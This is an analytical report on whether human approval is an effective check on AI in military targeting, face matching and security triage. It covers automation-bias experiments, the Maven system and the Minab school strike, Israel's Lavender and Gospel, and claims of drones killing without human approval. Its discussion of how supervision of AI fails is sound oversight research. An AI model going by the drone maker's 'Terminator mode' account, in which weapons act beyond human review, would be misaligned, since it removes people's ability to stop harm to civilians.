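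Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the cases in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched 20 per cent of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But these percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to follow advice, whether or not following it was a mistake. The participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they did little better than chance on their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

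In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both rates probably understate the influence of wrong advice, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up.

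The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behaviour was sensible, but military training may not be the cause. They were already much better at the task during practice, when they got 77 per cent of answers correct against the public's 52 per cent. They also knew more about AI and answered three years after the public did. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for such differences.

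Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and public were equally averse to algorithms, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of cases. These figures are doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect

236 × 5 × 4 / 9 = 524

easy rounds with AI advice. The cadets' figure rests on 516 rounds, so it appears to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI simply agreed with the cadet. A cadet who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed isn't rejecting anything.

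### Soldiers and targeting software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a close replica of software that supports targeting decisions, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

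The study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a machine simply because it is a machine. It doesn't show that they catch the machine's errors, because it compares advice from two sources, not correct advice with incorrect advice. An officer could approve 90 per cent of the targets that colleagues propose and 80 per cent of those that software proposes without examining either group carefully. The result is compatible with reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by software in Gaza.

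A smaller Australian experiment did vary whether the machine's output was correct. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, some of them wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the officers' decisions.

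Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. If the published estimates for one set of sharper clips are read as an ordinary logit model, participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera. Most of their mistakes were therefore shooting someone they should have spared. A correct label did not measurably help, but the estimates are also consistent with an improvement of nearly ten percentage points in the camera clips, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may be why they ignored them.

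Distrust of an automatic system can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

Surveys of officers' attitudes add less, because they don't measure whether an officer would notice a wrong recommendation when busy. Lushenko (2026) found in *AI, trust, and the war room* that officers at two US war colleges trusted AI more if it was precise, if people kept some control and if there was international oversight.

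### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators seemed to miss more signals the longer they sat at their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. In two-hour sessions, they missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call a loss of vigilance.

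The military experiments described above are too short to detect it. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian clips total about four minutes. Kahn and colleagues also point out that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A supervisor on a long watch is especially likely to make such errors.

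The experiments also expose people to far more machine errors than a supervisor normally meets. About half of the suggestions in the aircraft experiments were wrong, whereas fewer than one in a hundred of the face alerts that London police now receive are false. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds outside the laboratory, supervisors will be worst at catching errors where errors are rarest, and the cadets' 8.3 per cent would then be too optimistic for someone who has seen a system make no errors for six months.

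### Checking faces

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people matching unfamiliar faces without a machine's help err, on average, in 10 to 30 per cent of judgements, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than chance to nearly perfect.

Software can make people worse at matching faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person, different people or unresolved. The labels were right in 60 per cent of trials, wrong in 20 per cent and unresolved in the rest. With unresolved labels, participants recognised 74 to 88 per cent of matching pairs but only 40 to 69 per cent of pairs that showed two different people. They generally did worse when the label was wrong. A later paper, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching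 Task*, recounts that participants followed the labels even when the researchers told them to ignore them. In its own experiment, people relied on the algorithm more when they were short of time.

This bias also helps people when the label is right. At a border, nearly every traveller is the person in the passport, so an officer may stop expecting impostors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that software helped people with these rare mismatches, although it could also bias them. Ideally, a person would correct the software's errors and let the software correct theirs. According to the same paper, the few earlier studies of people working with such software found results far from this ideal.

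Experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software picked the most similar faces from a large database, and the participants had to find the applicant among them, if present. They made errors in more than half the cases with adults and more than 60 per cent with children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. A third group, specialist facial examiners, did about 20 percentage points better, so extended training or careful selection can help.

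These tasks are harder than a street check in that participants couldn't ask the person for a name, as a police officer can, but easier in that they sat at a desk and didn't have to decide before someone disappeared into a crowd.

### Security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes Microsoft's test of an agent that sorts suspicious emails. The researchers randomly divided 167 outside analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to class as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know an agent was involved. The remaining 56 also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons.

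With the agent's help, analysts' verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate than those of the control group. If accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts, the control group got at most

100 / 1.77 = 56 per cent

right, which is little better than chance. The agent clearly helped people who were struggling with these emails. This is different from showing that they could supervise it.

Microsoft studied how analysts supervised the agent and reports that they did not tend to accept its "malicious" verdicts without checking them. However, analysts in the trial were asked to review every email. In normal use, the product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts never see them.

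People seem to show more automation bias on difficult tasks. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports on an experiment in which people with a language model did better at routine work such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions when matching defences to complex attacks. Analysts who can't work out the answer themselves have little to check the model's answer against.

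*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* found the opposite tendency. Fifty-seven master's students each read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, and the researchers varied whether the final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI. The students tended to disagree with the recommendation when they thought it came from an AI. Like the Israeli study, this one measured reactions to the source, not whether the students detected errors.

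### Is human approval a safeguard?

Critics of targeting software often argue that human approval is not an effective safeguard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, call it a "flawed presumption" that such systems preserve human judgement. The argument is roughly that reviewers come to trust a machine that is usually right and, with many cases and little time, look less closely at each one and approve the wrong ones along with the right. On this view, the organisation can still point to a person who approved every action, and may drop other checks that would have worked better.

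The usual reply is that reviewers behave this way only in badly run organisations, and that with proper training, enough time and the authority to refuse, they would act much more like the careful reviewer than the hurried one. Shereshevsky adds that the critics often assume automation bias without evidence and overlook people's reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

The experiments support some premises on each side. The face studies and the 2016 review support the claim that people defer to machines, particularly reliable ones, but the Israeli and Australian studies show that soldiers don't always. Time matters, at least in face matching. The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, perhaps partly because of their training, but passport officers gained nothing from daily practice.

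None of these experiments tested the effect of authority, since no participant had to contradict a superior or explain afterwards why a missile got through. Kahn and colleagues concede that an army could cause the same harm through its procedures, by instructing its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Patriot crews in 2003 had been trained in much this way. A commander who wants more targets by evening could have a similar effect without giving any written instruction.

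The participants also differ from real supervisors. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers played junior security analysts and received course credit or a place in a raffle regardless of their performance. Nobody in any of these studies was in danger, and a survey on a laptop can't show whether fear would make an operator check the display twice or fire at once.

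Human approval provides some protection, because even the hurried reviewer stops 8 wrong alerts in 100. But a person's approval of an action is very weak evidence that anyone examined it.

### Explanations, delays, second reviewers and planted errors

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the Israeli study is likely to be cited in their favour. Giving participants more information made them as willing to approve the software's proposals as those of human officers. This is an improvement only if the proposals were right. An explanation should also make people more likely to reject a bad proposal, and a study that measures only approval can't establish this. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people verify the output work best.

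A designer can also delay the machine's advice until the person has formed a view. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on a tool for investigating security alerts, summarises research finding that this reduces over-reliance but may lead experienced analysts to rely on the machine too little. The tool shows the evidence for and against each possible kind of event, without recommending an answer.

The aircraft experiments had such a delay built in, since participants had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas Fysh and Bindemann showed the label next to the faces from the start. The delay may partly explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice so well, and their result may not carry over to a screen that shows the machine's answer first. Delays also slow the work. Fifteen extra seconds on each of 1,000 alerts add up to more than four hours, and a ship's crew under missile attack cannot wait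 fifteen seconds.

A second reviewer, like a second automatic test, helps most if the two make different mistakes. If two careful reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, only 4 of the 100 wrong alerts get past both, instead of 20 with one reviewer. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes earlier work in which people matched faces in pairs. Working together helped, but the pairs either did no better than their better member or did worse than independent errors would predict. A second reviewer helps even less with inattention. Two hurried reviewers who each examine a random tenth of the alerts would still let about 85 wrong ones through (0.92 × 0.92 × 100), and perhaps more if each assumes that the other has looked.

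*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations insert mistakes into an AI's output and record whether staff notice, much as companies send their employees fake phishing emails. The paper does not test whether such drills make people more careful, but even a small drill would measure how carefully they review now. If a manager hid 20 false alerts among a month's real ones, a careful reviewer might catch about 16 and a hurried reviewer one or two. The manager would need a reliable way to withdraw any planted alerts that reviewers approve before someone disconnects a hospital's server or launches a missile because of them.

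## Leaks, testimony and war reporting: targeting software and attacks without human approval

Outsiders learn how officers approve targeting software's proposals mostly from people who talked to reporters, manufacturers with products to sell, and wreckage. They cannot plant errors in software that an army is using in a war to see whether officers catch them. A witness may describe his own shift accurately without knowing whether other shifts worked the same way, and an official who speaks anonymously may want to shift blame to another office. Denials need as much care, because an army can deny a claim slightly different from the one its critics made.

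### How targeting software builds a list

Targeting software collects reports from many sources and turns them into a ranked list of things to attack. Suppose a drone films a lorry under some trees, a satellite image shows tyre tracks nearby, and a receiver picks up a radio signal from the same wood. The software puts all three on one map, calculates that they probably concern one object, and classifies that object, perhaps as a missile launcher. It then ranks the object against other possible targets and suggests an available weapon. A commander approves or refuses the strike.

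Armies keep their ranking formulas secret, but a simple hypothetical one would multiply a target's importance by the software's confidence that it has identified the target correctly. A launcher with importance 9 and confidence 0.5 would score 4.5, just below a known barracks with importance 5 and confidence 0.95, which would score 4.75. If a second drone sees the launcher and the confidence rises to 0.7, the launcher's score rises to 6.3 and it ranks above the barracks.

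The list can change like this all day and night, but a person must approve each strike. That person mostly sees the top of the list, so the ranking also determines which mistakes anyone can notice. Old entries are especially dangerous because, if the formula ignores the age of a report, a building classified as a barracks ten years ago keeps its score of 0.95 long after the soldiers have moved out.

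Ukraine's system for combining such reports is called Delta. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, sound detectors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and tracks whose drone is where. Avengers, a platform inside Delta, searches the video for Russian equipment. It finds up to 12,000 enemy "assets" a week, according to The Cipher Brief. That would be 624,000 a year, far more vehicles and guns than Russia is likely to have in Ukraine, so the figure probably includes repeated sightings or individual soldiers.

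Ukrainian officials say that Avengers filters information and that people validate the targets. The Cipher Brief doesn't report how often those people reject a target. According to CSIS, a typical strike with a single small drone involves three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack. The pilot usually watches the target on video during the approach, so a Ukrainian crew often gets a second look at the target, unlike an officer who approves a set of coordinates.

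### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts. Its successor, the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir, covers most of the steps from a first sighting to a strike. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In a public demonstration that Newsmax describes, the software compared the weapons available for use against an observed threat and gave a commander options.

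*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Another official, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury. That is about 342 a day, within a separate CSIS estimate, cited by Newsmax, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

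The number of strikes is therefore well supported, but "helped" is vague. Stanley's figure doesn't separate targets that Maven proposed from those that analysts had listed years earlier and then loaded into it. Officials who are expanding a system also have a reason to credit it with as much as possible.

*US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a more specific claim from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. They said that before the war, Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond.

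In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The Post's sources and the Pentagon may both be right if "select" means making the final choice. An officer who takes the top fifty entries from a ranked list of several hundred makes a choice, but the software has determined much of what he chooses from. The denial also covers only present practice, and the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

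### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (Zee News) reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

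US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, began an inquiry in March. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post summary of a CNN report, says investigators interviewed service members who took part in the attack, but the military delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

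The public therefore knows of the inquiry's contents only from officials who would not give their names and who said they could share only part of what they knew. Many articles repeat their account, but the articles are not independent of one another. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, for example, credits Bloomberg with the same details that appear in the Los Angeles Times.

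The officials say the error began years before anyone loaded the site into Maven. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

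The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the imagery was older than reported or it contained signs of a school that nobody recognised.

AI has a smaller role in these accounts than many headlines suggest. The school was already mislabeled when it was entered into Maven, which then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. No source says the software itself mistook the school for a military building. Officials say some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was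 at fault.

Someone familiar with the company's work told reporters that the company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. If so, the software probably did much less of this before the strike, and the staff would have relied on a check it didn't perform. That would be a serious failure, but one of training and procedure as much as of AI.

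People had removed other safeguards. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and the order for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise them. Before the war, the Defense Secretary had cut most of the teams that assess the danger to civilians. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

Proposed targets normally pass through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but all of them would probably have started from the same database entry. A team that mapped where civilians lived and gathered would have started from different information. The Los Angeles Times cautions that it is unclear whether that information would have been enough to raise doubts.

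A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had achieved nothing for human rights. The mission's conclusion about verification does not depend on whether Maven was involved.

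### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man.

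The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, because intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. Checking the person's sex could catch only errors where the software had marked a woman, so nearly all of the 3,700 would have passed the check.

Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the 10 per cent figure a "false positive rate", which would mean the share of all innocent people who were wrongly marked, much like the Met's false alerts per face scanned. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so that rate would have meant some 200,000 wrongly marked people, over five times as many as were on the whole list. The testimony makes sense only if 10 per cent is the share of people on the list who didn't belong there.

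Even that share is uncertain. The staff who checked the sample judged each person partly from the same kind of intelligence the software had used, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. One officer said the numbers changed with the definition of a militant, and that a broad definition included police and civil defence workers. An officer can learn little from an error rate measured at one threshold about the people a lower threshold adds.

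The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army thus acknowledged that analysts use a tool of this name, but it contradicted the officers on whether the tool scores people and how carefully anyone checked the results.

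Other evidence supports the officers' account of the scoring. In a 2023 talk that the Guardian later reported, the head of data science in the army's signals intelligence unit described a tool that looks for unknown militants by their likeness to known ones. The only evidence for the 20-second reviews is the officers' testimony. Six witnesses are much better than one, but they spoke to the same journalist, and they can't establish how officers in other units worked. If the software records when an officer opens and approves each file, the army could use those records to settle how long the reviews took.

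The Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes buildings instead of people as targets. In November 2023 the army confirmed on its website that the system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview the same year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 a day.

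### When approval becomes a formality

The usual explanation for careless approval is that the software proposes more targets than people can review. The published numbers support this less than one might expect. At 20 seconds each, officers needed

37,000 × 20 / 3,600 = 206 hours

to approve everyone on Lavender's list. Half an hour for each person would have taken 18,500 hours. That sounds impossible, but 100 analysts working eight hours a day would have finished in 23 days. If the testimony is accurate, the 20 seconds resulted largely from a decision about how many people to assign and how long to wait.

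The American pace was also manageable. Spending half an hour on each of 342 targets a day would take 171 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and Maven has more than 100,000 users. The actual workload was larger, because reviewers also had to review the proposals they rejected. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small". He now studies the subject from outside and gives no figure, so this is an informed judgement rather than testimony.

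Ukraine would find it much harder to review everything. Reviewing each of Avengers' 12,000 weekly sightings for half an hour would occupy 107 people every day of the week, in an army that is short of soldiers. But most sightings don't lead to a strike, so the army can reserve careful review for those that might.

More time helps only if the reviewer can see something that might prove the proposal wrong. An officer who spent half an hour on the Minab file, with its wrong label and old image, would probably have approved it with more confidence. With a new satellite image, the officer might have spotted the school in a minute or two. Experts quoted in an article carried by NDTV suggest an inexpensive check, in which software would compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person.

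The Cipher Brief recommends auditing how often people overrule the software, and treating an approval rate near 100 per cent as a warning when the workload is heavy. That is sensible, although careful officers would also approve nearly everything if the proposals were nearly always right. An army also has to find out afterwards what it hit. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features for doing so.

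### The "Terminator mode" claim

In all these cases, an officer at least approved the strike. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described an attack in which no one approved the strikes. He told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that ten small drones had killed Russian soldiers on their own near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the attack as a test and dates it to around mid-2024.

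By his account, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a chosen area in about ten minutes and then switched to a mode he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked whatever they recognised. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The operators saw no video, and they could not intervene after the switch, according to the Ukrainian news site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. They had authorised the attack in advance by choosing the area.

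No recording of the attack exists. Pilots later sent ordinary drones to the area and found several bodies and a destroyed truck. But artillery and piloted drones were killing people along that part of the front throughout the period, so finding bodies afterwards is not enough to tell which weapon killed them. Images of the same ground from just before the launch would make it much easier to tell whether the bodies and truck were already there.

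The date also needs explaining. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, another Ukrainian report, places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But the large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a small local counterattack. A reporter who knew the day and the unit could check this and other details.

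Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the subject. His current company, Aero Center, is developing a system of automatic interceptor drones, and he said that the government is discussing looser rules on autonomy with manufacturers. But it would be odd for him to invent a story that conflicts with official policy for an event at his own country's embassy. He also played the test down, calling it a single experiment that the army had not adopted.

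The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which can't be literally true of drones that steer themselves to a target their pilot has picked. Главком describes the rule as requiring a person to identify and confirm the target, which fits current practice better. It also quotes Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who says his unit does not use drones that choose targets on their own. He had no part in the test, so his statement doesn't contradict Kokhanovskyy's.

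The Tom's Hardware headline nevertheless presents the killings as fact. The claim still rests on one man's word, however many outlets have repeated it.

### V2U and Kargu-2

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of parts recovered from Russia's V2U attack drone and said that the drone could search for and choose targets by itself. The parts included a small commercial computer with an Nvidia processor. Such a computer can run a recognition model, but it can also run a navigation program, so the hardware alone doesn't establish what the drone did before it crashed. To check the claim, an independent laboratory would need the software, preferably from several drones. The Ukrainian service also has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants other countries to stop such components from reaching Russia.

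Kateryna Stepanenko, an outside specialist at the Institute for the Study of War, described less autonomy in Russian drones. She told Euromaidan Press that a Russian operator still has to determine the target before the drone can pursue it, and that the "automatic decision-making component is still missing". She was speaking of Russian drones in general and could have missed a rare model.

CSIS is less consistent. It says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, finds and identifies a target and chooses how to strike it without outside help, and that the V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, while urging the United States to start experimenting quickly, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", but offers no evidence for this there. The earlier judgement is more careful and agrees with Euromaidan Press'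 interviews. It is also compatible with the "Terminator" story, because a single trial doesn't count as fielding.

The best-known older case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" to pursue retreating opponents in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

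Many newspapers took this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the passage describes how the weapons were programmed, not a particular Kargu-2 choosing and killing someone. Главком also notes that no death was confirmed. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, though the company has an interest in reassuring its customers. The panel's report contains no flight log from a recovered drone, which could show which account is correct.

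### How strong each claim is

The table lists the claims from the best supported to the weakest.

| Claim | Who supports it | Reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forces used Maven widely against Iran | Pentagon officials, on the record | None; they are proud of it | Already established; a count of targets that Maven itself proposed would show its importance |
| A US missile hit the Minab school | Fragments, unnamed US officials, UN mission | Washington has not accepted responsibility | The Pentagon's report |
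| Gospel and Avengers propose targets that people review | The Israeli army; Ukrainian officials | None on the main point | Records of how many proposals people refused |
| Outdated intelligence led to the Minab strike | Unnamed officials, satellite images, the New York Times | The Pentagon declines to comment | The target file and its images |
| Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds | Six unnamed officers | The army says analysts examine each target | Times at which officers opened and approved files |
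| Centcom staff relied too much on Maven before Minab | Unnamed officials from the inquiry | Palantir sees no evidence of a software fault | The investigators' interviews |
| The V2U chooses its own targets | Ukrainian intelligence, from recovered parts | No published Russian specifications | Independent tests of its software |
| Ten Ukrainian drones killed soldiers in "Terminator mode" | One drone maker | Kyiv has not confirmed it | The unit, the date and images from before the launch |
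| A Kargu-2 chose and killed people in Libya | Press interpretations of the UN passage | STM says an operator must press a button | A flight log and evidence of a particular attack |

The Minab claims appear in three places because the evidence for them differs so much. Anyone can compare satellite images of the school, but only the people who prepared the strike can say what they expected Maven to check. If the Pentagon publishes its report, the claim about those expectations could move up several rows or be removed.

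The claims about drones may never be confirmed or disproved. A targeting program on a military network can keep a record of each approval for years, but any record on board a strike drone is destroyed when the drone explodes. If the drone flew without a radio link, the operator may have no video either. An army that wanted to prove its drones had obeyed the rules would have to record their settings before launch and keep those records where an investigator could find them.

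## Rules for weapons and targeting, and audits of compliance

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 would require senior officials to approve a drone like the ones Alexander Kokhanovskyy described, which fly to an area and attack whatever they recognise. They would have to approve it once before formal development and again before any unit received it. The directive would not forbid such a drone, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a number of news reports have wrongly described it as a ban.

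### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest public version dates from January 2023. The directive requires any weapon it covers to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper, "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can differ between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of the same weapon.

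Judgement in this sense means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which doesn't require controlling it by hand. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a two-kilometre square of desert for 20 minutes, knowing that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks. The commander has decided all of these things, although nobody picks the tank that the drone hits. The same order over a town would be much harder to defend, but the directive sets no rule that separates the two cases, so commanders, lawyers and reviewers have to distinguish them.

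Campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". It would probably exclude more weapons, though "meaningful" needs defining as much as the American term, "appropriate", does. The American wording is practical because it is flexible. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for each shot, would make Phalanx useless against a supersonic missile. But the wording also gives a reviewer no clear ground for refusing a weapon that the armed forces badly want.

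The requirements for testing are more specific. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. In the desert example, if the drone followed a tank towards a village, it would have to stop at the edge of the square or get an operator's input there. If jamming had cut the link, it could only stop. This limits where a mistake can happen but doesn't protect a bus that enters the square, so testers also have to measure how often the software misidentifies a bus as a tank.

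The directive also requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand. A display would be hard to reconcile with this requirement if it showed a silent aircraft the same way whether or not the ship's own identification equipment was working.

The senior review is in addition to the ordinary one. Before development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. It needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

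Some weapons don't need the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks on staffed sites or crewed vehicles or ships. Phalanx and Trophy fit this description when they fire at incoming missiles. Other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal means, such as jamming, used against objects. All of these still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

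Under the "supervised" condition, operators must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but they need not have a veto on each shot. The restriction to objects still leaves people at risk, because objects such as aircraft can have crews inside. In 2003, a Patriot battery apparently fired automatically at an American F/A-18 that its computer had classified as a ballistic missile.

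Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapon, so outsiders can't count how many proposals the senior reviewers approved or refused, or tell how strict the review is. Congress gets more information. The department must send Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires it to notify Congress of every waiver.

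### The update that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In early December, no new text appeared to be public. The department may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. The defence committees should know which, since the law requires the department to notify them of any change within 30 days.

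The updated directive must fit the general policy in NSPM-11, which calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A weapon whose supervisors can veto its actions could meet that definition, and so perhaps could one that a crew can only switch off after a mistake. The policy section does not require human judgement over the use of force, but it also does not direct the department to drop that requirement from the current directive, so the wording there could stay the same.

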